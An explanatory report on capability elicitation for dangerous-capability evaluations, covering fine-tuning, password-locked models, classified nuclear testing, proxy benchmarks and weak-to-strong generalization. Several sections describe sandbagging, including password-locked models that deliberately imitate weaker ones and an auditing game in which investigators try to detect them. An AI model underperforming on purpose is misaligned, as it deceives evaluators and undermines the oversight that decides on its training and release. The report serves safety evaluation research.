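# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities when no training data for the task can be assembled

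## What does fine-tuning a model to test its capabilities require?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon. AI developers use the results when deciding how to train a model further and whether to release it. The models tested are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word from a very large amount of text. There is no list of a model's skills to check, so an evaluator has to get the model to demonstrate them, and its score depends partly on how well the evaluator does that.

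Capability elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best possible performance on a task. Prompting takes the least work, since the evaluator only writes an instruction and reads the answer. Fine-tuning trains the model on the task itself. This requires training data, which for some dangerous tasks is secret, unsafe to compile or beyond what any human could write.

### Why a prompt can understate a model

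A model trained to predict text writes the kind of continuation its prompt suggests, which may be much worse than the best it can produce. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Chess gives cleaner examples because playing strength is easy to measure. Willison (2024) describes how the blogger Dynomight got OpenAI's GPT-4o to play far better without retraining it. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made a very large difference, and so did having the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one.

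Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on the written records of 16 million games. Against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, the model scored 69.6% from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that a random opening looks like poor play, and that the model therefore predicted the moves poor players would make next.

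Gaps like these can go unnoticed for a long time. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn previously unseen capabilities out of models long after release.

Greenblatt and colleagues offer three definitions that distinguish such cases. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. A prompt that itself supplies the skill is not reasonable. For example, if the task is to translate single French words into English, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to answer as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from an evaluator if the model possesses it but the evaluator doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

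Under these definitions, one successful prompt proves that a model has a capability, but no number of failed prompts proves that the model lacks it, because an untried prompt might work. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this consequence, and it is the main reason for testing with more than prompts.

### What training adds

A language model turns text into predictions by means of its parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the parameters so that the model imitates demonstrations. A demonstration is a worked solution, that is, an input $x$ together with a good answer $y$. The training program looks up the probability that the model currently gives to the demonstrated answer and computes a loss from it,

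$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/8, the loss is three bits. Once training has raised the probability to 1/2, the loss is one bit.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. Greenblatt and colleagues used, among other methods, a simple version called expert iteration. In each of fifty rounds, the model attempted 640 problems and they fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers. If the model never produces a good answer, there is nothing for the grader to reward.

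Both methods spare the evaluator from having to guess the right prompt. They may also counter sandbagging (performing below one's ability on a test, whether strategically or because of earlier training). If the model underperforms on the training tasks, its loss rises or its reward falls, and training pushes it to do better. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what this argument assumes, none of which fine-tuning guarantees. The demonstrations must be at least as good as what the model could do by itself, or the grader must be able to tell the model's best work from something worse. A model that would underperform on the test must also underperform on the training tasks.

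A model's score can still depend on how the task is prompted, even after fine-tuning. The LessWrong post *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5, fine-tuned to play chess, did much better when the earlier moves were given in one block than when they were split into alternating chat messages.

### The four ingredients

An evaluator who wants to fine-tune a model and learn something from the result may have, or lack, four things:

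- task inputs, meaning the problems themselves (in chess, board positions);
- demonstrations (positions paired with the best move);
- a grader (a chess engine that can score any move the model proposes);
- held-out answers (best moves for positions that played no part in the training).

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) had everything this kind of fine-tuning requires. In *Playing Dumb*, they studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a human with a given rating would make in a chess position. They picked out more than a million positions in which the model blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move, as judged by Stockfish, at higher ones. With the rating set below 1200, the model chose the best move in 14.4% of test positions. They then fine-tuned its final layer on positions paired with the best move, using a separate copy of the layer for each of 71 chess concepts,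 such as a threat to a particular piece. Accuracy at the same setting rose to 82.8% on held-out positions.

Now suppose the evaluator has no demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning is out, but Stockfish can still score whatever the model plays, so reinforcement learning remains. (Chess is a little too kind here, because an engine that can grade moves can also supply the best one. In programming, by contrast, a set of automatic tests can check a program that nobody on the team could have written.)

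Without a grader either, the evaluator has only chess positions and a model. The evaluator can still try prompting. This would work for Maia-2, because its rating setting serves as a kind of prompt, and raising it produces better moves. Maia-2 is therefore capable of strong play, but an evaluator who didn't know about the rating setting would miss this. The evaluator can also try label-free methods, which use task inputs but no correct answers from outside the model. Some train the model on labels it has produced itself, and others search its internal workings for the answer.

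If the inputs are missing too, the evaluator can only test the model on a different task and extrapolate. Redwood Research describes this as a normal part of capability evaluation, in which the developer builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, or contains easier pieces of it, and estimates the real risk from the result.

Fine-tuning a model to test its capabilities also requires held-out answers, to measure how its accuracy changes. Without them, Jiao and colleagues could still have fine-tuned Maia-2 and watched its moves change, but they could not have said that accuracy had risen from 14.4% to 82.8%, or that it had risen at all. Answers already used in training are no substitute, because a model can memorize them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, consider the extreme case of labels assigned at random.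 A model may memorize them all without getting any better at predicting new examples.

Training demonstrations and held-out test items are both problems with good solutions, so an evaluator who can't assemble one usually can't assemble the other, and a small supply has to be split between them. Greenblatt and colleagues could reserve 30% of their problems for elicitation and 20% for checking the outcome because each of their main tasks had thousands. With only 20 held-out problems and a model that solves half of them, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. Apart from sampling noise, Redwood Research worry that a model might sandbag on only one task. If an evaluator trains on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests on the other five, that task could fall in the test half and never be trained on.

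### Activations, probes and steering

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. In Karvonen's chess model, each layer has 512 activations at each character of the game record. Activations change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed unless someone retrains the model.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact about the input from a model's activations alone. Karvonen's probes classified the contents of each square of the board with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network of the same size. Jiao and colleagues trained probes on Maia-2 for 172 chess concepts. These probes averaged about 96% accuracy, with nearly the same result at every rating setting, including those at which the model played badly.

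Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the difference to the model's activations as it played. The model's score from random openings rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Jiao and colleagues amplified internal features linked to the relevant chess concept and raised Maia-2 from 14.4% to 42.7% at the low setting, well short of what fine-tuning had achieved.

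In both chess studies, the researchers still needed labels to use these techniques. Karvonen knew the players' ratings. Jiao and colleagues had a program that could determine with certainty whether a concept was present on the board, and they used positions with known best moves to choose how strongly to steer. These labels differ from the ones supervised fine-tuning needs, and they are easy to obtain in chess.

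### Drawing an ability out or putting it in

A model may score higher after training either because the training elicited an ability it already had or because the training taught it a new one. Donoway and colleagues note that the score before training does not show which happened, because a model can start with the same poor score whether the ability is latent or absent, and can improve with more data in either case.

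The amount of data needed is a better clue to whether fine-tuning is drawing out an ability the model already has or teaching it a new one. A language model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably continue with "4", with "2 × 2", or with a remark that this is a simple addition problem. It can already do all of these, so a single demonstration may be enough to show which one the evaluator wants. Donoway and colleagues put this in terms of information. If the model has $m$ equally likely rules for the task and one example rules out all but one of them, that example removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty, or four bits for 16 rules. Teaching a new ability takes more examples. If a task has 50 separate components and each example shows one of them at random, the model will need about 225 examples on average to see every component at least once.

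To measure the difference, Donoway and colleagues define a quantity called excess description length (EDL). For $n$ training examples it is

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right].$$

The first term is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and the second is the average loss of the finished model on fresh examples. The sum estimates how much the model learned from the training data that also helps on new examples. With random labels, it is about zero. Donoway and colleagues note that these are toy models, but experiments on real language models suggest the same thing. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes needs only a single example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*,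 training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

If four demonstrations turn a hopeless model into a good one, the model probably had the skill already. With a hundred thousand worked solutions, it could have learned the skill from the data, which is why Greenblatt and colleagues treat very large fine-tuning runs as teaching. The number of examples is only a rough guide, though. A simple trick takes few examples to teach, and some of the early improvement in any run may come from learning the expected answer format, which is why Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself. The Maia-2 result looks like elicitation for two other reasons. The retrained layer can only reweight what the rest of the network has already computed, and Jiao and colleagues had chosen positions that the model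 solves at a higher setting. An evaluator testing for a dangerous capability does not know beforehand that the model can do the task.

If fine-tuning teaches the model a new skill, whether that makes the test misleading depends on what access outsiders have to the model. If they can only send it prompts, counting the new skill overstates the danger. If they can download the parameters and fine-tune the model themselves, a skill that takes little training to teach is also a danger, though the definition of possession given by Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately excludes it. EDL could help an evaluator tell whether fine-tuning taught a skill or drew out one the model already had, but computing it requires training examples with known answers and a held-out set of more such examples.

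## Why can the training data sometimes not be assembled?

An evaluator may be unable to get worked solutions to a dangerous task because a government keeps them secret, because writing them down would produce something close to a weapons manual, or because nobody can solve the task. These obstacles can overlap, but what is missing depends on the obstacle. Secret solutions still exist, so someone could train a model on them, though probably not the company that built the model. Even if nobody can solve the task, a program may still be able to check an answer.

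### Secret answers

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of secrecy. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act classes information about them as Restricted Data. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes anything the government has removed from the category. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until a Department of Energy official rules on it.

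People outside government can create Restricted Data too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' rules on *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party produced without a government contract. So if an AI developer hired nuclear engineers to write worked solutions from public sources alone, they could classify the solutions, and most of the developer's staff would then not be allowed to read them.

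The same rules normally treat basic physics and chemistry as open, along with civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how nuclear material is produced. Detailed weapon designs and the details of the critical steps in producing the material are normally secret. An evaluator can therefore write plenty of questions about nuclear engineering, but not about the parts where someone building a weapon would probably need the most help.

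The U.S. Code's title on *The Public Health and Welfare* requires government contractors to agree not to let anyone see Restricted Data until the government has investigated that person's character, associations and loyalty and decided that access would not endanger national security. The Code also forbids exchanging Restricted Data with other nations outside authorized forms of cooperation, which makes the data even harder for an evaluator abroad to get.

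OpenAI ran into these limits when it tested GPT-4.5 in early 2025. One nuclear engineer wrote all of its test questions: 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and 87 that required expert knowledge of nuclear and radiological topics. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It added that OpenAI had used no classified information or Restricted Data and so could not assess certain steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement.

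Anthropic has worked since April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, trying to get harmful help from them. Anthropic did not disclose the findings of an early pilot, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). But NNSA did give the company a list of signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that NNSA wrote this list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared.

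Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations. To test it without exchanging secrets or users' data, the company took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones. NNSA confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the right labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, though in real use it flagged some conversations about Middle East news.

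This got some knowledge out of a secret setting, but it would not let anyone fine-tune a model to test its nuclear capabilities. That requires knowing which answers are correct, and the labels only mark which questions are worrying.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier matters. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She may be right about Claude, but the rule on privately produced information only makes sense if people can work out restricted facts from open science. An evaluator would want to know whether a model can do the same.

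### What developers learn from classified tests

Government testing expanded on 5 May 2026, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* reports that developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements from 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated.

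In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 told federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register, tells the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role in the government's new voluntary testing program, but DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies are taking part.

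A developer may thus learn how the government rates its model, and perhaps what kinds of request to watch for. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it receives the correct answers. It is unclear whether the government's evaluators fine-tune the models or only prompt them, which matters a good deal if the test finds nothing. Some of a developer's staff may know more than the company does. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* mentions researchers with security clearances who consult on AI safety, but they could not share secrets with uncleared colleagues.

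A test can also use data that exists but is private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. Developers can't train on data they never see, which makes it useful as held-out answers.

The government might be able to do the fine-tuning itself, since it already has some of the equipment. NNSA (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though for scientific research and not for testing dangerous capabilities.

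The Pentagon has also discussed letting companies train models on classified military data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes secure data centers where a copy of a model would be trained on the data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only rarely and with a clearance.

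The Pentagon's plan to train AI models on military data is meant to make them more useful to the military, but the same arrangement would let a government evaluator fine-tune a copy of a model on secret solutions and test how well it then performed. The government would probably have to keep that copy to itself. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* describes experts' concern that a model trained on classified data could reveal it to users not authorized to see it.

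### Answers too dangerous to write down

Information can be dangerous without being classified. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* restricts the spread of some unclassified nuclear information, such as details of security measures at nuclear facilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that it will publish material on AI and nuclear threats only after experts have reviewed it.

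In biology and chemistry, much of the relevant science is already in journals and textbooks, but it is scattered and contains mistakes. Demonstrations are only worth training on if they are correct and reasonably complete, so whoever compiled them would have to gather the pieces and correct the mistakes. The resulting collection of solutions to the problems of making a weapon would be as useful to a terrorist as to an evaluator, and someone could steal it or a model fine-tuned on it.

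Evaluators often substitute proxy questions, which test knowledge related to the dangerous task. Li and colleagues' *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a well-known set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and cost more than $200,000 to develop. A later version has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues published their questions because they thought private tests were holding back research on measuring and reducing misuse.

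A proxy like this supplies all four ingredients, but for a different task. The questions are the inputs, the answer key is the grader, and the evaluator can use some of the correct choices as demonstrations and hold back the rest. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations would teach a model to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, which is quite different from helping a person carry out an attack.

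The results for GPT-4.5 show how large the difference can be. Before OpenAI added safety measures, the model answered 83% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. On long-form questions about creating a biological threat, the same version scored anywhere from 0% to 59%, depending on the stage of the process. The scores aren't directly comparable, since a model can guess at multiple-choice questions, but an evaluator who had only the WMDP result would not have known about the weak stages. (With the safety measures in place, the model scored 0% on every stage because it refused to answer, which is why government evaluators may want models without safeguards.)

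An evaluator can sometimes get a grader even for a hazardous subject, as OpenAI did for its long-form questions. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed marking schemes with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, marked the answers, and a biosecurity expert checked its marks. But a detailed marking scheme contains much of a good answer, so few people can safely have a copy.

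OpenAI tested laboratory skill more safely, using 108 questions based on commonly published procedures. Each question introduces a serious error into a procedure, describes the result and asks how to fix the procedure. The question writer knows the correct answer from having introduced the error, and nobody has to write anything hazardous. GPT-4.5 got 18% right, while the median among 19 scientists with PhDs was 42%.

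Repairing one planted error does not show that a model could plan a long project, notice a mistake nobody had pointed out, or guide an inexperienced person through the physical work. It is also hard to establish how closely a proxy score tracks these abilities, because someone would have to test models on the real task.

### When the grader is a laboratory

In biology and chemistry, the most reliable way to check an answer is often to try it. OpenAI has worked with laboratories at Los Alamos to assess biological risk, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) expected the work to produce the first evaluation of its kind. But reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than a single study does. Greenblatt and colleagues ran fifty rounds of expert iteration, with 32,000 attempts in all. If each attempt needed a week-long experiment, those fifty rounds would take almost a year, even if the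 laboratory could run all the experiments in a round at once.

For the most dangerous tasks, the experiments may also be illegal. International treaties ban the development and production of biological and chemical weapons but allow protective and other peaceful work. An evaluator who wanted to make a dangerous agent to check a model's answer would have to be sure that this counted as protective. Even if it did, making the agent would create the danger that the evaluation was meant to prevent.

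### Tasks nobody can do

Training data for some tasks can't be assembled because the tasks are too hard for any human, even though they are neither secret nor hazardous to write about. The main example is AI research. Developers want to know whether a model could do it, because it might then speed up the development of more powerful models.

OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on questions from its job interviews, and the model scored about 80%. But OpenAI notes that these tasks take one hour, whereas real research projects take from a month to more than a year. OpenAI also had models try to reproduce code changes its employees had already made, and checked the results with hidden tests. Both methods rely on work that people have already done, and there are no demonstrations of research beyond human ability.

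An evaluator who cannot assemble training data may still have a way to grade a model's answers. OpenAI's MLE-bench gives a model 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. In a typical contest, a program compares each entry's predictions with the correct values, so it could score an entry that was better than any human's. A program can also check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, even if no mathematician could have found the proof.

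Much research has no reliable way to check whether the work is good. If a model proposed a five-year research plan, experts might be unable to tell whether it was brilliant or only sounded good. Grading can be wrong even for ordinary programming. OpenAI had to revise a set of software problems called SWE-bench partly because its tests were rejecting correct solutions. People found those mistakes because they could understand the solutions, but they may not be able to understand a model's work when it exceeds their own.

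### What is missing in each field

Training data is usually easiest to assemble for cybersecurity. An evaluator can set up a practice computer with a known weakness, let the model attack it, and have a program check whether the attack succeeded. Worked solutions are available for many weaknesses that software makers have since repaired. The table shows roughly what a developer outside government can get. "Proxy only" means that material exists for a safer, related task but generally not for the dangerous one.

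| Field | Task inputs | Demonstrations | Grader | Held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Available, though some government tests are secret | Available for repaired weaknesses; hazardous for others | Often a program | Available, but a model may have seen public ones |
| Biological | Mostly proxy only | Proxy only; real ones are hazardous to compile | Answer keys and expert marking schemes; experiments are slow and may be unsafe or illegal | Mostly proxy only |
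| Chemical | Mostly proxy only | Proxy only; real ones are hazardous to compile | Answer keys; experiments are slow and may be unsafe or illegal | Mostly proxy only |
| Nuclear | Available for open topics; secret for weapon details | Secret for weapon details | Answer keys for open topics; people with clearance for the rest | Secret for weapon details |
| Superhuman research | Available as unsolved problems | None | A program or measurement for some tasks; none for others | Only where someone can establish the result independently |

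## How few, how weak and how distant can the demonstrations be?

An evaluator who can't assemble a full training set may still obtain a few real solutions, a larger number of mediocre ones, or good solutions to a safer task. It is hard to find out on an ordinary model whether any of these would be enough, because if the score stays low after training, nobody can tell whether the demonstrations were inadequate or the model never had the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues wanted models with hidden capabilities that they already knew about, and they made their own because natural examples are rare.

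### Locking a capability behind a password

A password-locked model performs well only when a particular password is in the prompt. To make one, Greenblatt and colleagues collected answers to the same kind of problem from a strong model and a weak one, and combined them into a two-part training set:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \,\cup\, \{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\; y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

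Here $x$ is a problem, and $y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)$ means the weak model wrote the answer $y$. In the first part of the set, each problem comes with an answer from the weak model. In the second part, the password (pwd) appears before and after each problem, and the answer comes from the strong model. Supervised fine-tuning on both parts produces a model that imitates the weak model by default and the strong model when the prompt contains the password.

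The researchers test whether an elicitation method can raise the model's score without the password. Because they know the password, they can measure what the model can do and how much of that ability the method recovered.

The main experiments covered four tasks: writing programs, solving math problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large test of academic and professional subjects. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and on most tasks they imitated a weak model with 1 billion.

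On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer is more informative and harder to memorize than a multiple-choice one. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits, while every line of a program shows the standard expected.

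The researchers needed only one worked solution for training, but they also needed hundreds of test problems they could grade. They trained on the solution 256, 512 or 1,024 times and reported whichever number of passes gave the best average score on the test problems. An evaluator with one secret solution and no way to grade anything else would have to guess how many passes to use.

The password can also be the language and notation of a problem. In one variation, the model was good at math problems in English but bad at similar problems in Spanish with a different notation. A few good solutions in the Spanish format were enough to unlock the model. This setup is closer to natural cases, such as the chess models whose play depended on how the game was presented to them.

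### Demonstrations with mistakes in them

Sometimes the only available demonstrations come from a weaker model or from people who aren't very good at the task. Greenblatt and colleagues tried demonstrations from Llama-7B, an early open model that often got the answers wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B, but often far below what they could do with the password, and more demonstrations of the same quality did not make up the difference. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think a shortfall of this kind weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

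Even good demonstrations can leave a shortfall in performance if the model can't imitate them closely. In explaining faulty programs, training on reference explanations left a large shortfall, but training on explanations written by the strong model itself nearly closed it. This is little help to an evaluator, who has no samples of the hidden capability to train on.

It is a little surprising that the locked models outdid Llama-7B at all, since training rewarded them for copying it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this effect at OpenAI. They trained a small "teacher" model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger "student" on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

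$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 50%.

When a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the PGR was typically about 50% on standard language tasks, but only about 10% for predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer. On chess puzzles it was close to zero with the weakest teachers, though it could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size.

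Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the student already knows. For example, a teacher might sort film reviews into favorable and unfavorable ones but mislabel some sarcastic ones. A large student model can already tell the two kinds of review apart, and doing so matches most of the teacher's labels. To reproduce the mistakes too, it would have to learn the extra pattern of which reviews the teacher gets wrong, and that takes more training. The experiments support this explanation, because larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

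If this is right, a student that trains for too long will start to learn the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because finding that moment requires correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns, on theoretical grounds, against training the student too much. It derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the teacher and the training objective.

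Stopping training early did little to help with the password-locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues looked for a point during training at which the model did better than at the end. They found one only for math with Llama-7B's demonstrations, and the benefit was small.

Burns and colleagues had more success when they added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But none of their methods worked in every setting, and this one might backfire on a sandbagging model because it would reinforce the model's bad predictions.

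Flawed demonstrations from people could also work less well than these experiments suggest. Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behavior well, so those models might copy a person's mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes.

### Demonstrations from another subject

The evaluator may instead have good demonstrations, but only for a different subject. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area, such as algebra, and tested them on others, such as geometry. In math, this worked as well as training on all the areas together. On MMLU, whose subjects are further apart, it usually worked, though the results varied more. Unlocking also carried over between programming and math, and usually did so when each subject had its own password. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model represents "the right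 answer" in general more strongly than "the right answer in biology".

All of these subjects were locked, so the model underperformed on the training problems as well as on the test. The researchers also tried leaving one subject out of the locking and taking the demonstrations from it. They write that this "isn't very effective", but the evidence in their appendix is more limited. Unlocking took about as many demonstrations as usual, but the lock had spread to the subject they left out, so this was not a clean test of training on something the model already does properly.

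Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked to sandbag, and the other three were benign. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text in a practice computer system. Both were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated a much smaller Llama model when they underperformed.

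At first, the investigating team could not train the models, and they judged only one of the five correctly. They could then fine-tune the models on demonstrations written by a stronger model, Claude. They used one demonstration at a time, expecting this to restore a sandbagging model's performance but improve a benign model's only slightly. The table shows some of the gains, including several that the researchers measured after the game. The last two rows are for a small model that the team knew was benign and used for comparison.

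| Model | Demonstration from | Tested on | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Science questions | Capture the flag | 17 |
| Cedar | Science questions | Tic-tac-toe | 41 |
| Oak | Reasoning puzzles | Capture the flag | None |
| Oak | Capture the flag | Capture the flag | 35 |
| Baobab (benign) | Science questions | Science questions | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (benign) | Reasoning puzzles | Reasoning puzzles | 10 |
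| Llama-3.1-8B (benign) | Programming | Reasoning puzzles | 10 |

One demonstration of the tested task fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. Demonstrations of other tasks did almost nothing for Oak but helped Cedar, except when they came from tic-tac-toe. Training on a reasoning puzzle raised Oak's score on such puzzles by 7 points but did not change its capture-the-flag score.

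This makes sense because Oak wasn't sandbagging on the puzzles, so training on puzzle demonstrations had no sandbagging to correct. Redwood Research's argument for fine-tuning excludes this case by assumption. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities have particular reason to worry about a model like Oak, because a model that sandbagged only on weapons questions would be doing so where demonstrations are hardest to get.

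Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not replace demonstrations of the task. Taylor and colleagues also tried this, and it brought out no hidden performance in either Cedar or Oak. Earlier studies had succeeded with this kind of training, but they often used data much closer to the tests.

The lock alone can't explain 22 points of Oak's 35-point gain, because the password improves its capture-the-flag score by only 13 points. Perhaps Oak could always have done better than it did with the password, or perhaps the demonstration taught it something about handling the tools. The procedure also overstates the gains somewhat, because the team kept whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement on the test. With 78 exercises, the standard error of a single score can be nearly 6 points, so the best of several scores will tend to be high partly by chance.

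An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do will mostly welcome a result where the model scores higher than it does with the password. Tic-tac-toe is an exception. Most of the models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, but their opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had been shown. An evaluator with few dangerous tasks would have to make sure that the demonstration didn't similarly give away the answers to the test.

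The gains are much less useful for telling whether a model was sandbagging. A benign model gained ten points, which is not far from the 13 points Oak was holding back, and the investigators still judged only two of the five models correctly after training them. Taylor and colleagues conclude that training underperformance away may be more practical than detecting it.

Distant data may be more useful when a model lacks practice or knowledge than when it is sandbagging. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that training on harmless data from a related field closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry performance between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

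### Demonstrations of easier problems

The evaluator might instead stay within the subject and train on problems easy enough for someone to solve. Easy-to-hard generalization is improvement on hard problems after training only on easy ones with known answers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured it with the supervision gap recovered (SGR),

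$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}},$$

where all three scores are on hard test problems. "Easy" and "Hard" are the scores after training on easy and hard examples, and "Unsupervised" is the score of the same model when it only gets the question. This baseline suits an evaluator better than the one in the PGR, which starts from the teacher's score. A strong model may beat its weak teacher without any training, in which case some of the gap recovered owes nothing to the labels.

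Hase and colleagues tested language models, chiefly Llama-2-70B, on school and college science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. They counted both fine-tuning on 160 examples and putting eight or ten worked examples in the prompt as "training". The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. They suspect that easy examples lead the model to apply what it knows about true and false answers, however hard the question. To check that the examples weren't merely showing the answer format, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format and found that the difficulty of the examples still affected the results.

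Easy data can even be the better choice if experts make mistakes on the hard problems. In one experiment, Hase and colleagues assumed that hard examples are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. On hard science questions, training on easy data worked better than training on hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are plausible in specialized fields.

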